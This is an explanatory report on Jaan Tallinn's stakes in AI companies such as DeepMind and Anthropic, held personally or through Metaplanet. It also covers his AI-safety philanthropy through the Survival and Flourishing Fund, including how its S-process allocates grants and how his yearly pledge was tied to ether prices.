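# Jaan Tallinn's AI investments through Metaplanet and his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund

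## Jaan Tallinn, Metaplanet and its stakes in AI companies

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer, investor and philanthropist who made his fortune from Skype, the internet calling service. The World Economic Forum's *Jaan Tallinn* describes him as a founding engineer of Skype and of Kazaa, an earlier file-sharing program, with a degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu. He invests in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced AI systems, and gives grants to groups that work on the dangers of such systems. Most of the grants follow recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications on behalf of its donors.

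Tallinn's concern about AI dates from March 2009. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, which draws on a 2023 interview, he began as a sceptic but changed his mind after spending four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a San Francisco airport restaurant. Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was already warning that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Tallinn later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor, though he was far less well known than Elon Musk.

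An investor receives equity, or part-ownership of the company, which he can later sell at a profit or a loss. He often also gets information that the company does not publish and some influence, such as a board seat or a say in who takes one. A donor gets no equity and has no right to information or influence, though a grantee may send him reports and may well listen to his views.

Databases of startup deals sometimes list donations as investments. NFX's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile in a directory of startup investors, lists a $30 million "seed" round for LawZero in June 2025 in the same table as his two Anthropic investments. LawZero is a nonprofit research organisation and has no shares to sell, so Tallinn's money was a gift.

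### Metaplanet

Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet Holdings, was founded in 2011 and is based in Tallinn, Estonia. The startup database KANDO lists its registered name as Metaplanet Holdings OÜ; "OÜ" is the suffix for an Estonian private limited company. The firm is unrelated to the Japanese company Metaplanet, which holds bitcoin.

Altss' *Metaplanet Holdings*, an entry in a directory of investment firms, describes the firm as "evergreen", with a small team. An ordinary venture capital fund raises money from outside investors for a fixed term, often about ten years, and has to sell its holdings by the end of that term to pay those investors back. An evergreen firm has no end date and can reinvest the proceeds of its sales. Tallinn therefore doesn't have to sell a stake in an AI company to meet a fund's deadline, so his decision to hold or sell is better evidence of his own judgement than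 a fund manager's decision would be of theirs.

The firm says it aims to back "positive deep technologies that support humanity’s long-term survival" at an early stage. Investors use "deep technology" to mean products based on new science or engineering. Altss adds that most of the money has gone to science-heavy projects, and that Metaplanet also pays for non-commercial research that could reduce existential risks from AI and other technologies. By this account, not all of Metaplanet's spending is investment.

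AI is one part of Metaplanet's broad portfolio. The *Metaplanet* page on Fundable, a deal database, lists 71 investments, eight of them as lead investor, and includes biotechnology, health care and software alongside AI and machine learning as areas of focus. The firm's 2025 deals on StartupIntros are mostly Baltic: Vok Bikes, which makes electric cargo bikes, the share-trading app Lightyear, and Aerones, whose robots maintain wind turbines. Lightyear has no obvious connection to humanity's survival, so either Metaplanet's stated aims leave room for ordinary local venture investing or the firm interprets them loosely.

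Sources differ on the size of Tallinn's typical investment. NFX gives a range of $10,000 to $500,000 for him personally. Semafor reported in 2023 that he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, an average of roughly $1 million each, which is twice the top of the NFX range. Both could be right if he made many small investments and a few very large ones, and he presumably made at least one very large investment, since he led a nine-figure funding round. Semafor's count of startups also exceeds the 71 that Fundable lists for Metaplanet. Semafor counted everything Tallinn had backed, so part of the gap may be companies he holds outside the firm, and part may be deals that Fundable missed.

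### DeepMind

DeepMind, the first of the two large AI cases, was founded in Britain in 2010, before Metaplanet existed. Semafor reports that Tallinn was an early investor and sat on the company's board until Google bought it in 2014. Semafor does not report how much he invested or what percentage he owned, and it names Tallinn himself, not Metaplanet, as the backer. If he first invested in 2010, Metaplanet cannot have made that investment, although he could have transferred the shares to it later.

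A board seat is the strongest form of influence that a minority investor normally gets. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and vote on the largest decisions, including whether to accept an offer to buy the company. But each director has only one vote among several, and the seat lasts only while the company has an independent board. Google bought out DeepMind's outside shareholders when it acquired the company, so Tallinn's formal position in one of the leading AI developers lasted four years at most. Google then decided how the laboratory would develop, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

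### Anthropic

Tallinn met Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, through MIRI some time before Anthropic was founded. Amodei worked on AI at Google and then at OpenAI, where he advanced the large language models that led to ChatGPT. Tallinn regularly met him and others at OpenAI and offered to fund its safety research, but Semafor reports that he ultimately put no money into the organisation. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, so funding its safety work would have looked more like making a grant than buying a stake.

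During the pandemic, Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company and contacted him immediately. He declined to tell Semafor what they discussed. People familiar with the matter told the outlet that Amodei and his colleagues were leaving partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. Tallinn then led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, its first large sale of shares to investors. Tallinn says he had doubts even then, because a new safety-focused lab would also be another competitor in the AI race.

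The lead investor in a round negotiates the price and terms for everyone in it, and often, but not always, invests the most. The $124 million is the total from all investors, so Tallinn's own share was smaller, and possibly much smaller, because at least four others took part. Semafor's account does not give his share. The company's entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Polaris Ventures, among the other investors.

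Tallinn, who had led the Series A, also bought shares in the Series B, which raised $580 million. NFX dates the Series A to May 2021 and the Series B to April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the Series B, and two of his associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part. Tallinn's holding therefore consists of at least two blocks of shares, bought about a year apart and very probably at different prices.

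Tallinn's influence at Anthropic took a different form from his influence at DeepMind, as he took no seat on Anthropic's board. He wanted a director who shared his worries, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. This gives an investor less influence than a seat of his own, because a director owes his duties to the company rather than to the shareholder who suggested him, and cannot simply pass on what he learns in the boardroom. The first investors' influence also shrank as bigger ones arrived. By the time of the Semafor interview, Google had put $300 million into Anthropic, more than double the entire Series A.

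These accounts do not make clear whether Tallinn or Metaplanet owns the Anthropic shares. Semafor and the EA Forum both name Tallinn as the investor, and NFX lists the two rounds under his name. This is only weak evidence of a personal holding, because journalists and databases commonly name the person when the investment was made through a holding company. StartupIntros lists Tallinn and Metaplanet separately among the investors in Lightyear's 2025 round, so it seems that he sometimes invests in his own name, occasionally alongside the firm. That slightly favours taking the names in the Anthropic accounts literally.

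### The 2026 listing and the value of the stake

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest stock market listing on record. It priced the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had previously indicated (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*). The sale raised $81 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*), roughly 650 times what the company had raised in the round that Tallinn led. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that the company will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the stock.

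For an early shareholder, the main change is that his stake now has a public price. Before a listing, a company's value is based on what its last investors agreed to pay, and a shareholder who wants to sell needs to find a buyer and often get the company's consent. After the listing, anyone who knows how many shares he holds can calculate their value each day.

Such a calculation can be done for Anthropic's founders. According to FutureSearch, which publishes estimates of AI researchers' wealth, the final prospectus lists Tom Brown, one of the seven co-founders, as holding 240.8 million shares. These were worth $23.4 billion at the first day's close and almost exactly $20 billion at the offer price. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* gives the latter figure for each founder.

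The same calculation for Tallinn requires his share count, but he may not appear in the prospectus that listed Brown's. A prospectus in the United States has to list the holdings of directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, but it can leave out an early investor who owns less.

One could instead estimate the value of his stake from the size of his original investment, but that figure is missing from the reports of the round. Dividing the investment by the company's value just after the round would give the fraction he first owned. Each later round creates new shares and shrinks that fraction. If five later rounds each issued new shares amounting to a tenth of the enlarged company, and he neither bought nor sold shares, he would keep 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, of his original fraction. Multiplying the remaining fraction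 by the company's market value would give the value of his stake.

At the first day's close, $1 billion of Anthropic stock was about 10.3 million shares, less than a twentieth of what Brown holds. Fortune reported on the day of the listing that the venture firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion, about sixteen times its investment. At that multiple, Tallinn would have needed to invest $62 million, half of the Series A, to end up with $1 billion. However, Sound Ventures is not among the investors listed on the EA Forum for the first two rounds, and if it came in later, it probably paid much more per share than he did. In that case, a much smaller investment in 2021 would have been enough.

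These sums make a billion-dollar holding plausible if he kept most of his shares, but they do not prove that he has one. Dina still described him as an early investor in Anthropic in December 2026, but that does not show how much he has kept. Semafor had already called him a billionaire in 2023, more than three years before the listing, without putting a figure on his wealth.

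## How Tallinn's grants are decided

Tallinn gives most of his money through intermediaries, which lets him fund dozens of groups a year without evaluating each one himself. The earliest was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that took his donations and granted them to other organisations. In 2019 BERI gave about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). That was roughly enough for SFF's first round of grants, which totalled $2.01 million in the last quarter of 2019, according to its list of *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

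SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, arranges for them to be evaluated and recommends grants to donors, mainly Tallinn, who decide whether to pay. It also has a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity, in this case the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor gives up ownership of the money when paying it into such a fund, usually takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the charity on where to send it. The charity nearly always follows the advice but legally has the final say.

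A company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), builds the software that SFF uses and runs its operations. SFC also pays some grants, including early grants to for-profit companies. Survival and Flourishing.org (SAF), later renamed Survival and Flourishing Projects, was a separate project that made smaller grants, including some to individuals. The EA Forum's entry *Survival and Flourishing* describes SAF and SFF as related entities.

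Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed the S-process, the method by which SFF turns evaluators' opinions into grant amounts. He also co-founded BERI and is still its volunteer president. BERI once distributed Tallinn's money and now receives some of it through SFF. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.229 million for three projects that use BERI as their receiving charity.

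Tallinn takes a more direct part in the Initiative Committee, which began work in 2024. According to SFF's *Initiative Committee*, he discusses possible grants with Critch and a second adviser, Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous members vote on them. The committee takes no applications and approaches groups itself. Its listed grants for 2024 range from $16,000 for a scholar to $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They total about $16.6 million, compared with $19.86 million in that year's main S-process round.

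One of them was an unconditional gift of $200,000 to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He was also one of SFF's evaluators that year, according to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Anonymity may protect the committee's voters from lobbying, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether they have conflicts of interest.

### The S-process

The "S" in "S-process" stands for simulation. A round takes six to eight months and begins with an application, which also counts as a request for a speculation grant. This is an early grant that one of a group of "Speculators", each chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, can approve in as little as a week. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* reports about 40 Speculators in February 2025, with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start.

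If the round's final recommendation is larger than the group's early grant, SFF pays the difference. Otherwise, the group keeps the early grant and gets nothing further.

Speculators also do the first screening of applications. A speculation grant guarantees that the evaluators will consider an application. An evaluator can admit an application without one, but SFF says that more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

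Speculators have a reason to predict what the evaluators will like, because SFF refills their budgets according to how well their grants score in the next round. In SFF's own example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 to allocate and recommends $50,000 for an institute. The evaluators' figures give that grant a score of $33,000, meaning it is worth as much as $33,000 would be if every dollar were as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn chooses the total refill for all Speculators, and in this example he sets it at three times their combined score. Alice's refill is therefore $99,000, which raises her remaining budget from $150,000 to $249,000. She never receives any of this money herself. She can recommend grants that the evaluators will probably dislike, but her budget shrinks if she does so often.

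The evaluators are called Recommenders, and the panel changes from round to round. According to one participant in a 2021 round, Tallinn invited candidates for the panel, then chose among them partly by rules of thumb, such as seeking a variety of perspectives, and partly at random.

For each application, each Recommender sets a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the group already has. In the 2021 version, a Recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would do no good, and how the curve bends between those two points. The curve can never rise. Only the relative heights of a Recommender's curves matter, so doubling them all changes nothing.

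The software then calculates a provisional table of grants. The Recommenders meet to discuss it, and choose their topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for any number of topics. They revise their curves and the software recalculates the table, until the curves become final at the end of the last meeting.

Meanwhile, the funder draws his own curve for each Recommender, which sets the value of letting that person direct another dollar. He can give a higher curve to a Recommender he trusts more, but he will still usually spread his money over several people because the curves fall with each additional dollar. He can adjust the resulting amounts before he settles on his grants.

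### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $0.9 million to divide between two Recommenders, A and B. He values the first dollar he leaves to A at 1 and the first he leaves to B at 0.5. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching 0 when that Recommender has $1.2 million. He gives each dollar to the Recommender for whom he values it more. A ends up with $0.7 million and B with $0.2 million, at which point another dollar to either is worth about 0.42.

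Two groups, X and Y, have applied. A values the first dollar to X at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 5. Each value falls in a straight line, reaching 0 when that group has received $1 million. B wants to fund only Y.

If A and B take turns allocating a small sum at a time, A will have put $200,000 into X by the time B has spent all $200,000 on Y. A keeps funding X until X has $600,000, when A values the next dollar to X at 4. Y already has $200,000 from B, so A values the next dollar to Y at 4 as well. A then splits the last $100,000 to keep the two values equal, giving about $33,000 to X and $67,000 to Y. X ends up with about $633,000 and Y with about $267,000.

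If A instead ignores B's gift, A treats Y as unfunded and starts giving to it once X has $500,000. X then finishes with about $567,000 and Y with about $333,000.

SFF appears to use the version in which A counts B's gift. When it announced its second 2023 round, SFF (2023) explained that the algorithm distributes money "by taking turns" among the Recommenders, using their curves to set priorities. Turns would be unnecessary if each Recommender ignored what the others had given, because the order would make no difference. SFF also included grants from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme that Tallinn funded, in that round's calculation to avoid overfunding groups that had applied to both.

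This limits B's influence. If A had directed the whole $0.9 million, X and Y would have received the same amounts, because A gives less to Y when B gives more. B changes the outcome only by giving a group more than A wants it to have. For example, if A thought Y worthless, Y would still get B's $200,000. SFF accepts this consequence, and says that the system generally favours applications that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, rather than those that excite every Recommender.

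### What Tallinn delegates and what he keeps

Tallinn has others judge individual applications. He publishes his philanthropic priorities, but Recommenders may support work outside them. He chooses the Recommenders himself, sets his own curves for deferring to each of them, and makes the final adjustments. He also sets the Speculators' total refill.

Tallinn can ignore the results of the S-process, since SFF's rules expressly allow funders to make grants that the process did not endorse. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before that year's S-process round had finished. The Recommenders' figures later came out at $223,000. Tegmark and Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the round's other funder. SFF disclosed the grant in its announcement. Although the results are only advice to Tallinn, in practice they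 must carry a lot of weight, since he could hardly recheck dozens of applications himself.

### The 2025 round

SFF expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million in grants in 2025, but the total came to $34.33 million, all of it from Tallinn, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Twelve Recommenders took part, three of them anonymously. Six were on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track focused on concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track focused on people whom AI might leave behind.

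| Source of recommendation | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | none | $3.58 million |

The three Freedom Track Recommenders directed almost as much as the six on the Main Track, and about three and a half times the top of their estimate. A Recommender can direct only as much as the funder's curves allow, so the amount must largely reflect Tallinn's choice. The $14 million didn't have to go to work on freedom, because Recommenders could fund applications from any track. Groups that had applied under neither special theme received $18.91 million, while only $1.11 million went to groups that had applied under freedom alone.

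MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, is an example of how far the tracks overlapped. It was recommended for $1.607 million, with $1.561 million from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. Two of the Main Track's Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. According to a participant's 2021 description of the rules, Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest, the panel votes on them, and nobody with a conflict can fund the group concerned. The small Main Track share is consistent with that rule. But a Recommender with a conflict could still answer the panel's questions about the group, and worked alongside the people deciding on its grant.

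The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated evaluator whose curves are the equally weighted average of all the Recommenders' curves. It helps groups that many Recommenders like but few put first. FAR AI, an AI safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 through it. The simulated evaluator directed only about a tenth of the money, so most of the grants still depended on individual Recommenders' enthusiasm.

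More than a quarter of the total, $9.71 million, was in matching pledges, which SFF introduced that year. A group gets this money only if it raises donations from others by a deadline. It chooses its own matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. FAR AI chose 25 cents, so it has to raise $2.876 million elsewhere to collect its full pledge of $719,000.

A group that asks for less per outside dollar gets more weight in the calculation. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the method:

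1. The software works out each group's grant without matching, and how much the Recommenders value that grant.
2. It works out the value again with the outside donations that the pledge would probably attract, and divides this figure by the first to get a "leverage multiplier".
3. It multiplies every Recommender's curve for the group by that number and runs the allocation again.

In the worked example, a multiplier of 1.3 for Y would raise its total from about $267,000 to about $333,000, at X's expense.

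SFF wants the pledges to bring in other donors and make groups less dependent on its own funders. Groups can choose not to take part, but they then compete against others whose curves the software has raised. A group that takes part but is bad at fundraising can lose money the Recommenders thought it should have. The pledges are not legally binding, and each payment needs the funder's final approval.

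### Criticism from a Recommender

A Recommender in the second round of 2021, which distributed $9.6 million, later criticised the process in detail. The panel had held four long meetings and spent many hours reading, which the Recommender thought was far too little for the sums involved. The Recommender also said that reputation and personal connections within effective altruism had counted for a great deal, and that most of the money had gone to groups that openly identified with the movement. The Recommender had only praise for the other panel members' efforts and blamed the incentives.

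One of those incentives is to grow, or at least to claim plans to grow, and it follows from the shape of the curves. Suppose a Recommender draws a straight line that reaches zero at $200,000, and the round's money runs out when the next dollar to any group is worth half as much as this group's first dollar. The group gets $100,000. If it persuades the Recommender that it could use $400,000, the line reaches zero at $400,000 instead and the group gets $200,000, even though its plans for the first $200,000 are the same. Recommenders can correct for this by bending the curve, but the critic thought they had not done so nearly enough.

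By 2024 SFF had added the specialised tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender. For 2026 it announced separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach groups it had not funded before. These changes bring in more kinds of applicants and evaluators, but they do less to reduce the advantage of being known to the right people, because an applicant still has to persuade a Speculator first. Five of the nine Recommenders SFF named in 2025 were also on its public list of Speculators, but SFF excludes a Recommender's own figures when it scores grants they made as a Speculator.

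### Companies among the grantees

SFF also recommends money for companies, where the line between a grant and an investment is less clear than it was for LawZero. Four companies on the 2025 list (Ovelle Bio, Ulyssean, Augur and Seldon Labs) received recommendations totalling $1.066 million, about 3 per cent of the round. Ulyssean and Seldon Labs are public benefit corporations, which can pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit but still have shareholders.

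Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, accounts for $667,000, most of that sum. Of this, $559,000 came from the Main Track and $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. At least two Recommenders publicly dissociated themselves from the recommendation, so Ovelle is also a clear case of enthusiasm counting for more than consensus.

Under SFF's 2026 terms, a company can receive either a "non-dilutive grant" or an investment, and SFF decides which case by case. "Non-dilutive" means the company issues no new shares, so its existing owners keep their full stakes. A company that receives a grant also gets an award letter.

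The 2025 announcement does not show which of the two Ovelle or the others received. SFF lists the purpose of all four payments as "general support", the same words it uses for charities. The announcement's footnotes cover speculation grants, matching pledges, payments split between two charities and Recommenders' objections, but not shares.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Ulyssean's money was a grant. After the 2025 round, SFF reran the simulation with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million to show other donors where more money would do the most good. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists Ulyssean for a further $40,000 in the smaller case and $260,000 in the larger one. It would be odd for SFF to suggest the company to donors if it thought of it as an investment. In the 2026 round, Ulyssean's money was for "AI verification and security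 tools", a narrower purpose that also makes a grant seem more likely. Ovelle is not on the list, and its $667,000 could have been a grant or an investment.

The Initiative Committee has also funded companies. In 2024 it gave $500,000 to Saturn Data for prototypes of hardware that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips, and a total of $1.2 million to HitRecord's AI safety project, which is a limited liability company. SFF lists both on a page of "gifts and grants". If that description is accurate, Tallinn sometimes pays a company for work he wants done without taking shares in it.

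## How much money moves through each channel

Tallinn reports his giving in "endpoint grants", which go to organisations that will spend the money on their own work, such as research or campaigning. Money he gives to an intermediary counts only once the intermediary has passed it on to such an organisation.

SFF's start-up money came from Tallinn through BERI. Adding up the transfers to BERI, to SFF and to the groups in SFF's first round counts the same money three times and gives $6 million, although those groups received only about $2 million. Counting only the first transfer gives the right amount but perhaps the wrong year, because an intermediary can hold money for a long time before granting it.

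*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* puts the year's endpoint grants at $22 million, but notes that $1.9 million of this went to four organisations that make grants themselves, so part of it probably shouldn't count towards that total. It lists one of the four as "PPF", presumably the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations to spend much later and may not pass them to an endpoint for decades.

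### Pledged, recommended, disbursed and received

A report of Tallinn's giving may use the amount he promised, the amount SFF recommended, the amount he or an intermediary paid out, or the amount the groups doing the work received, and these figures can differ widely for the same grants. In April 2025 he said he had pledged at least $10 million to that year's SFF round, and SFF later recommended $34.33 million. When SFF announced the results, only $6.74 million had gone out, all of it in speculation grants. That sum includes $0.59 million paid to groups whose early grants exceeded their final recommendations.

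Another $18.47 million was awaiting payment, and the remaining $9.71 million was in matching pledges. The round will pay out $34.92 million if every group raises enough from other donors, and $25.21 million if none does. Tallinn called the pledges an experiment and said he was making them because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

A project may also receive slightly less than SFF's donors pay. Many grantees are not charities, so their grants go to a host organisation, which usually keeps a small percentage for administration. For example, grants to AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, go to Ashgro.

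Some pledges have no recipient yet. SFF advertises a prize of $5 million to $20 million on its home page for starting inspections in which leading AI laboratories check each other's security under independent supervision. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, plus another $5 million "at a 1:2 matching rate with other funders". The prize would reach $20 million if he adds $1 for every $2 from others, with $10 million from him and $10 million from them. The money won't count as an endpoint grant until somebody wins the prize.

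### The 2020 pledge

*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* committed him to giving, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. He reported his results each April or May on LessWrong, a forum whose users often write about AI risk.

Tallinn's commitment for 2024 was $42 million, or 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($2,100). According to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, his donations funded $51 million of endpoint grants. That total excludes the $2.0 million he spent on administration and philanthropic software.

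| Year | Lowest ether price | Commitment | Endpoint grants | Grants divided by commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $107 (implied) | about $2.15 million (implied) | $4.3 million | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | 1.5 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $22.9 million | 1.2 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $43.2 million | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0 million | $51 million | 1.2 |
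| Total | | about $102 million | about $143 million | 1.4 |

The commitment in the first row is an estimate. *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* gives his grants, $4.3 million, but not his commitment, which he said he had beaten "by about 2x". That implies a commitment of about $2.15 million, or 20,000 times an ether price of about $107. Ether traded close to that price in the market crash of March 2020, so the same formula seems to have applied from the start.

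For 2022 and 2023, Tallinn published one total with overheads and one without. The table uses the lower figures, which are $22.9 million rather than the $23 million headline in *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*, and $43.2 million rather than the $44 million in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024). Excluding the $1.9 million that went to grant-making organisations in 2021, he still gave 1.4 times what he owed that year.

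Tallinn's commitment was cautious because it used the year's lowest price. Ether was near its 2021 low in the first days of January and later traded above $4,000. At that price 20,000 coins were worth more than $80 million, but Tallinn owed $14.4 million. A late rise in the price could not increase what he owed, because it could not raise the year's low.

The dollar totals overstate the growth in his generosity. His grants rose twelvefold between 2020 and 2024, but ether's yearly low rose about twentyfold. At those lows, the 2020 grants were worth about 40,000 ether and the 2024 grants about 24,000. If he paid for the grants with ether, he gave up fewer than 24,000 in 2024, since he would have made most payments at prices above the low.

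The yearly figures may also omit a "substantial charitable project" that Tallinn mentioned in his 2021 overview. He had not counted it but said he would probably report it later, adding that the S-process alone could not handle such an amount. He did not mention it in the next three overviews, so it is unclear whether the jump in 2023 includes it.

Most of the 2023 money went to fairly small grants. Diziet, a commenter on that year's overview, listed the ten largest, which add up to $14.0 million, about a third of the total. The top two were $2.8 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation and $1.846 million for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR and tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

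Tallinn's pledge ended with 2024, and the overview for that year is the latest on his LessWrong profile. He wrote in it that his philanthropy would continue, but set no new minimum. He had already made more than $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025, not counting delayed 2024 grants, so he seems to date a grant by when he makes it, not when it is paid. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest in light of his expectations about AI, he said that he had none, that his timelines were uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

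### Why SFF's totals are different

SFF's figures are a poor substitute for Tallinn's own because they omit grants he makes by other routes. In 2024, the main S-process round and the Initiative Committee totaled about $36.5 million, which was $14.5 million less than his endpoint grants. SFF ran that year's round for Tallinn alone, so the smaller figure includes no other donor's money. Grants outside SFF probably explain part of the gap. Timing may explain another part, since SFF announces some recommendations late in the year and the payments follow the next year.

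In other years SFF's totals include money that isn't Tallinn's, such as the Future of Life Institute's in 2023. That year's totals also overlap with those of Lightspeed Grants, because some groups that Lightspeed recommended had already received the money as speculation grants. According to its notes, SFF counts those sums as Lightspeed's in the total for recommendations, but as SFF's or SFC's in the total for payments. Adding Lightspeed's recommendations to SFF's payments would therefore count the same dollars twice.

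### The 2026 Main Round

SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million in its 2026 Main Round, more than twice the top of its earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million. That estimate included $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million for each of the two specialised tracks. It did not include the year's three themed rounds.

Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested alongside Tallinn in Anthropic's Series A, was the second funder in the SFF round. SFF lists the amount each funder is to give each group, and these amounts add up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. The remaining $0.5 million or so could be speculation grants that exceeded the final recommendations, as in 2025. Of Tallinn's share, $25.1 million is outright and $9.0 million is in matching pledges, so he may end up paying less.

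Tallinn's share of the round is therefore close to the $34.33 million recommended to him in 2025, and nearly all of the growth comes from Moskovitz joining. Tallinn's share still exceeds the top of SFF's estimate, as his total did the year before. This suggests that SFF's published budgets are a weak guide to how much he will give.

Moskovitz appears in 70 of the list's 115 entries, always with Tallinn, and their shares are often very unequal. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, is listed with $3.011 million from Moskovitz and $671,000 from Tallinn. A matching pledge makes up $493,000 of Tallinn's share. Crediting Tallinn with the combined total would overstate his grant more than fivefold.

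### Grants and stakes compared

Tallinn's grants can be compared only roughly with his investments, because grants are money he gives away each year, while a stake in a company is wealth he still holds and has not turned into cash. A 0.1 per cent stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion would be worth $1.5 billion, about 29 times his endpoint grants for 2024 and ten times those for all five pledge years combined.

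The gap is smaller when the stake is converted into yearly spending. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year. At that rate, a $1.5 billion stake would pay for $75 million of grants a year, roughly one and a half times the 2024 figure. The owner may also owe tax on the gain from a sale, early shareholders often have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, and a large sale can push down the price.

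Measured by how much Tallinn has put into each, the two channels are of similar size, though the comparison is loose. Semafor reported in 2023 that he had invested more than $100 million in startups over his career. His endpoint grants came to about $49 million for 2020 to 2022 and another $94 million for 2023 and 2024. These figures leave out his giving before 2020 and his investing since 2023. Tallinn publishes yearly totals for his grants but apparently not for Metaplanet's investments. If his AI stakes are now worth far more than his grants, it is because shares can rise in value, whereas grant money is gone once the grantee has spent it.

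### Where the grant money comes from

Cryptocurrency is the best-documented source of the money. Tallinn told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his personal wealth in it, when he was explaining an unusual gift to Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. He gave Faculty 350 ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $316,000. The gift was to pay for work on AI safety.

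He gave the coins directly because selling them first would have meant paying capital gains tax. If he had bought them for almost nothing and owed tax at 20 per cent, selling $750,000 worth would have left him with $600,000 to give. The 2020 pledge also suggests that his giving is linked to his cryptocurrency holdings, since its formula ties what he owes to the value of ether, which he holds. So does his remark in the 2021 overview that he would probably report his uncounted charitable project later "if ETH price holds".

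Faculty received money through both channels. Tallinn had been a seed investor in the company, using ordinary currency, and by 2020 Metaplanet held just under 9 per cent of its shares. The gift bought him no further shares, but as a part-owner he stood to gain a little from anything that raised the company's value. In this case, at least, the gift and the investment came from different assets.

No public record shows Metaplanet's returns paying for a grant. Tallinn presumably received a large sum when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but the amount is not public and nobody has traced it to his later giving. There is also no evidence so far that he has sold Anthropic shares to fund grants, or donated the shares themselves. An indirect link is harder to rule out, because a donor who owns valuable shares can afford to give away more of his cryptocurrency, and that would not show up in any list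 of grants.

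## Tallinn's reasons for doing both, and the objections

Tallinn has explained several times why he invests in companies whose products he thinks could wipe out humanity. Over the years he has become less confident that an investor can make those companies safer, and now puts more hope in governments and public pressure.

In 2020 Tallinn thought that commercial aims and safety overlapped. Explaining his gift to Faculty, he told Kahn that transparent and explainable AI was already useful in medicine, and might also "make it much safer to deploy something that is smarter than us".

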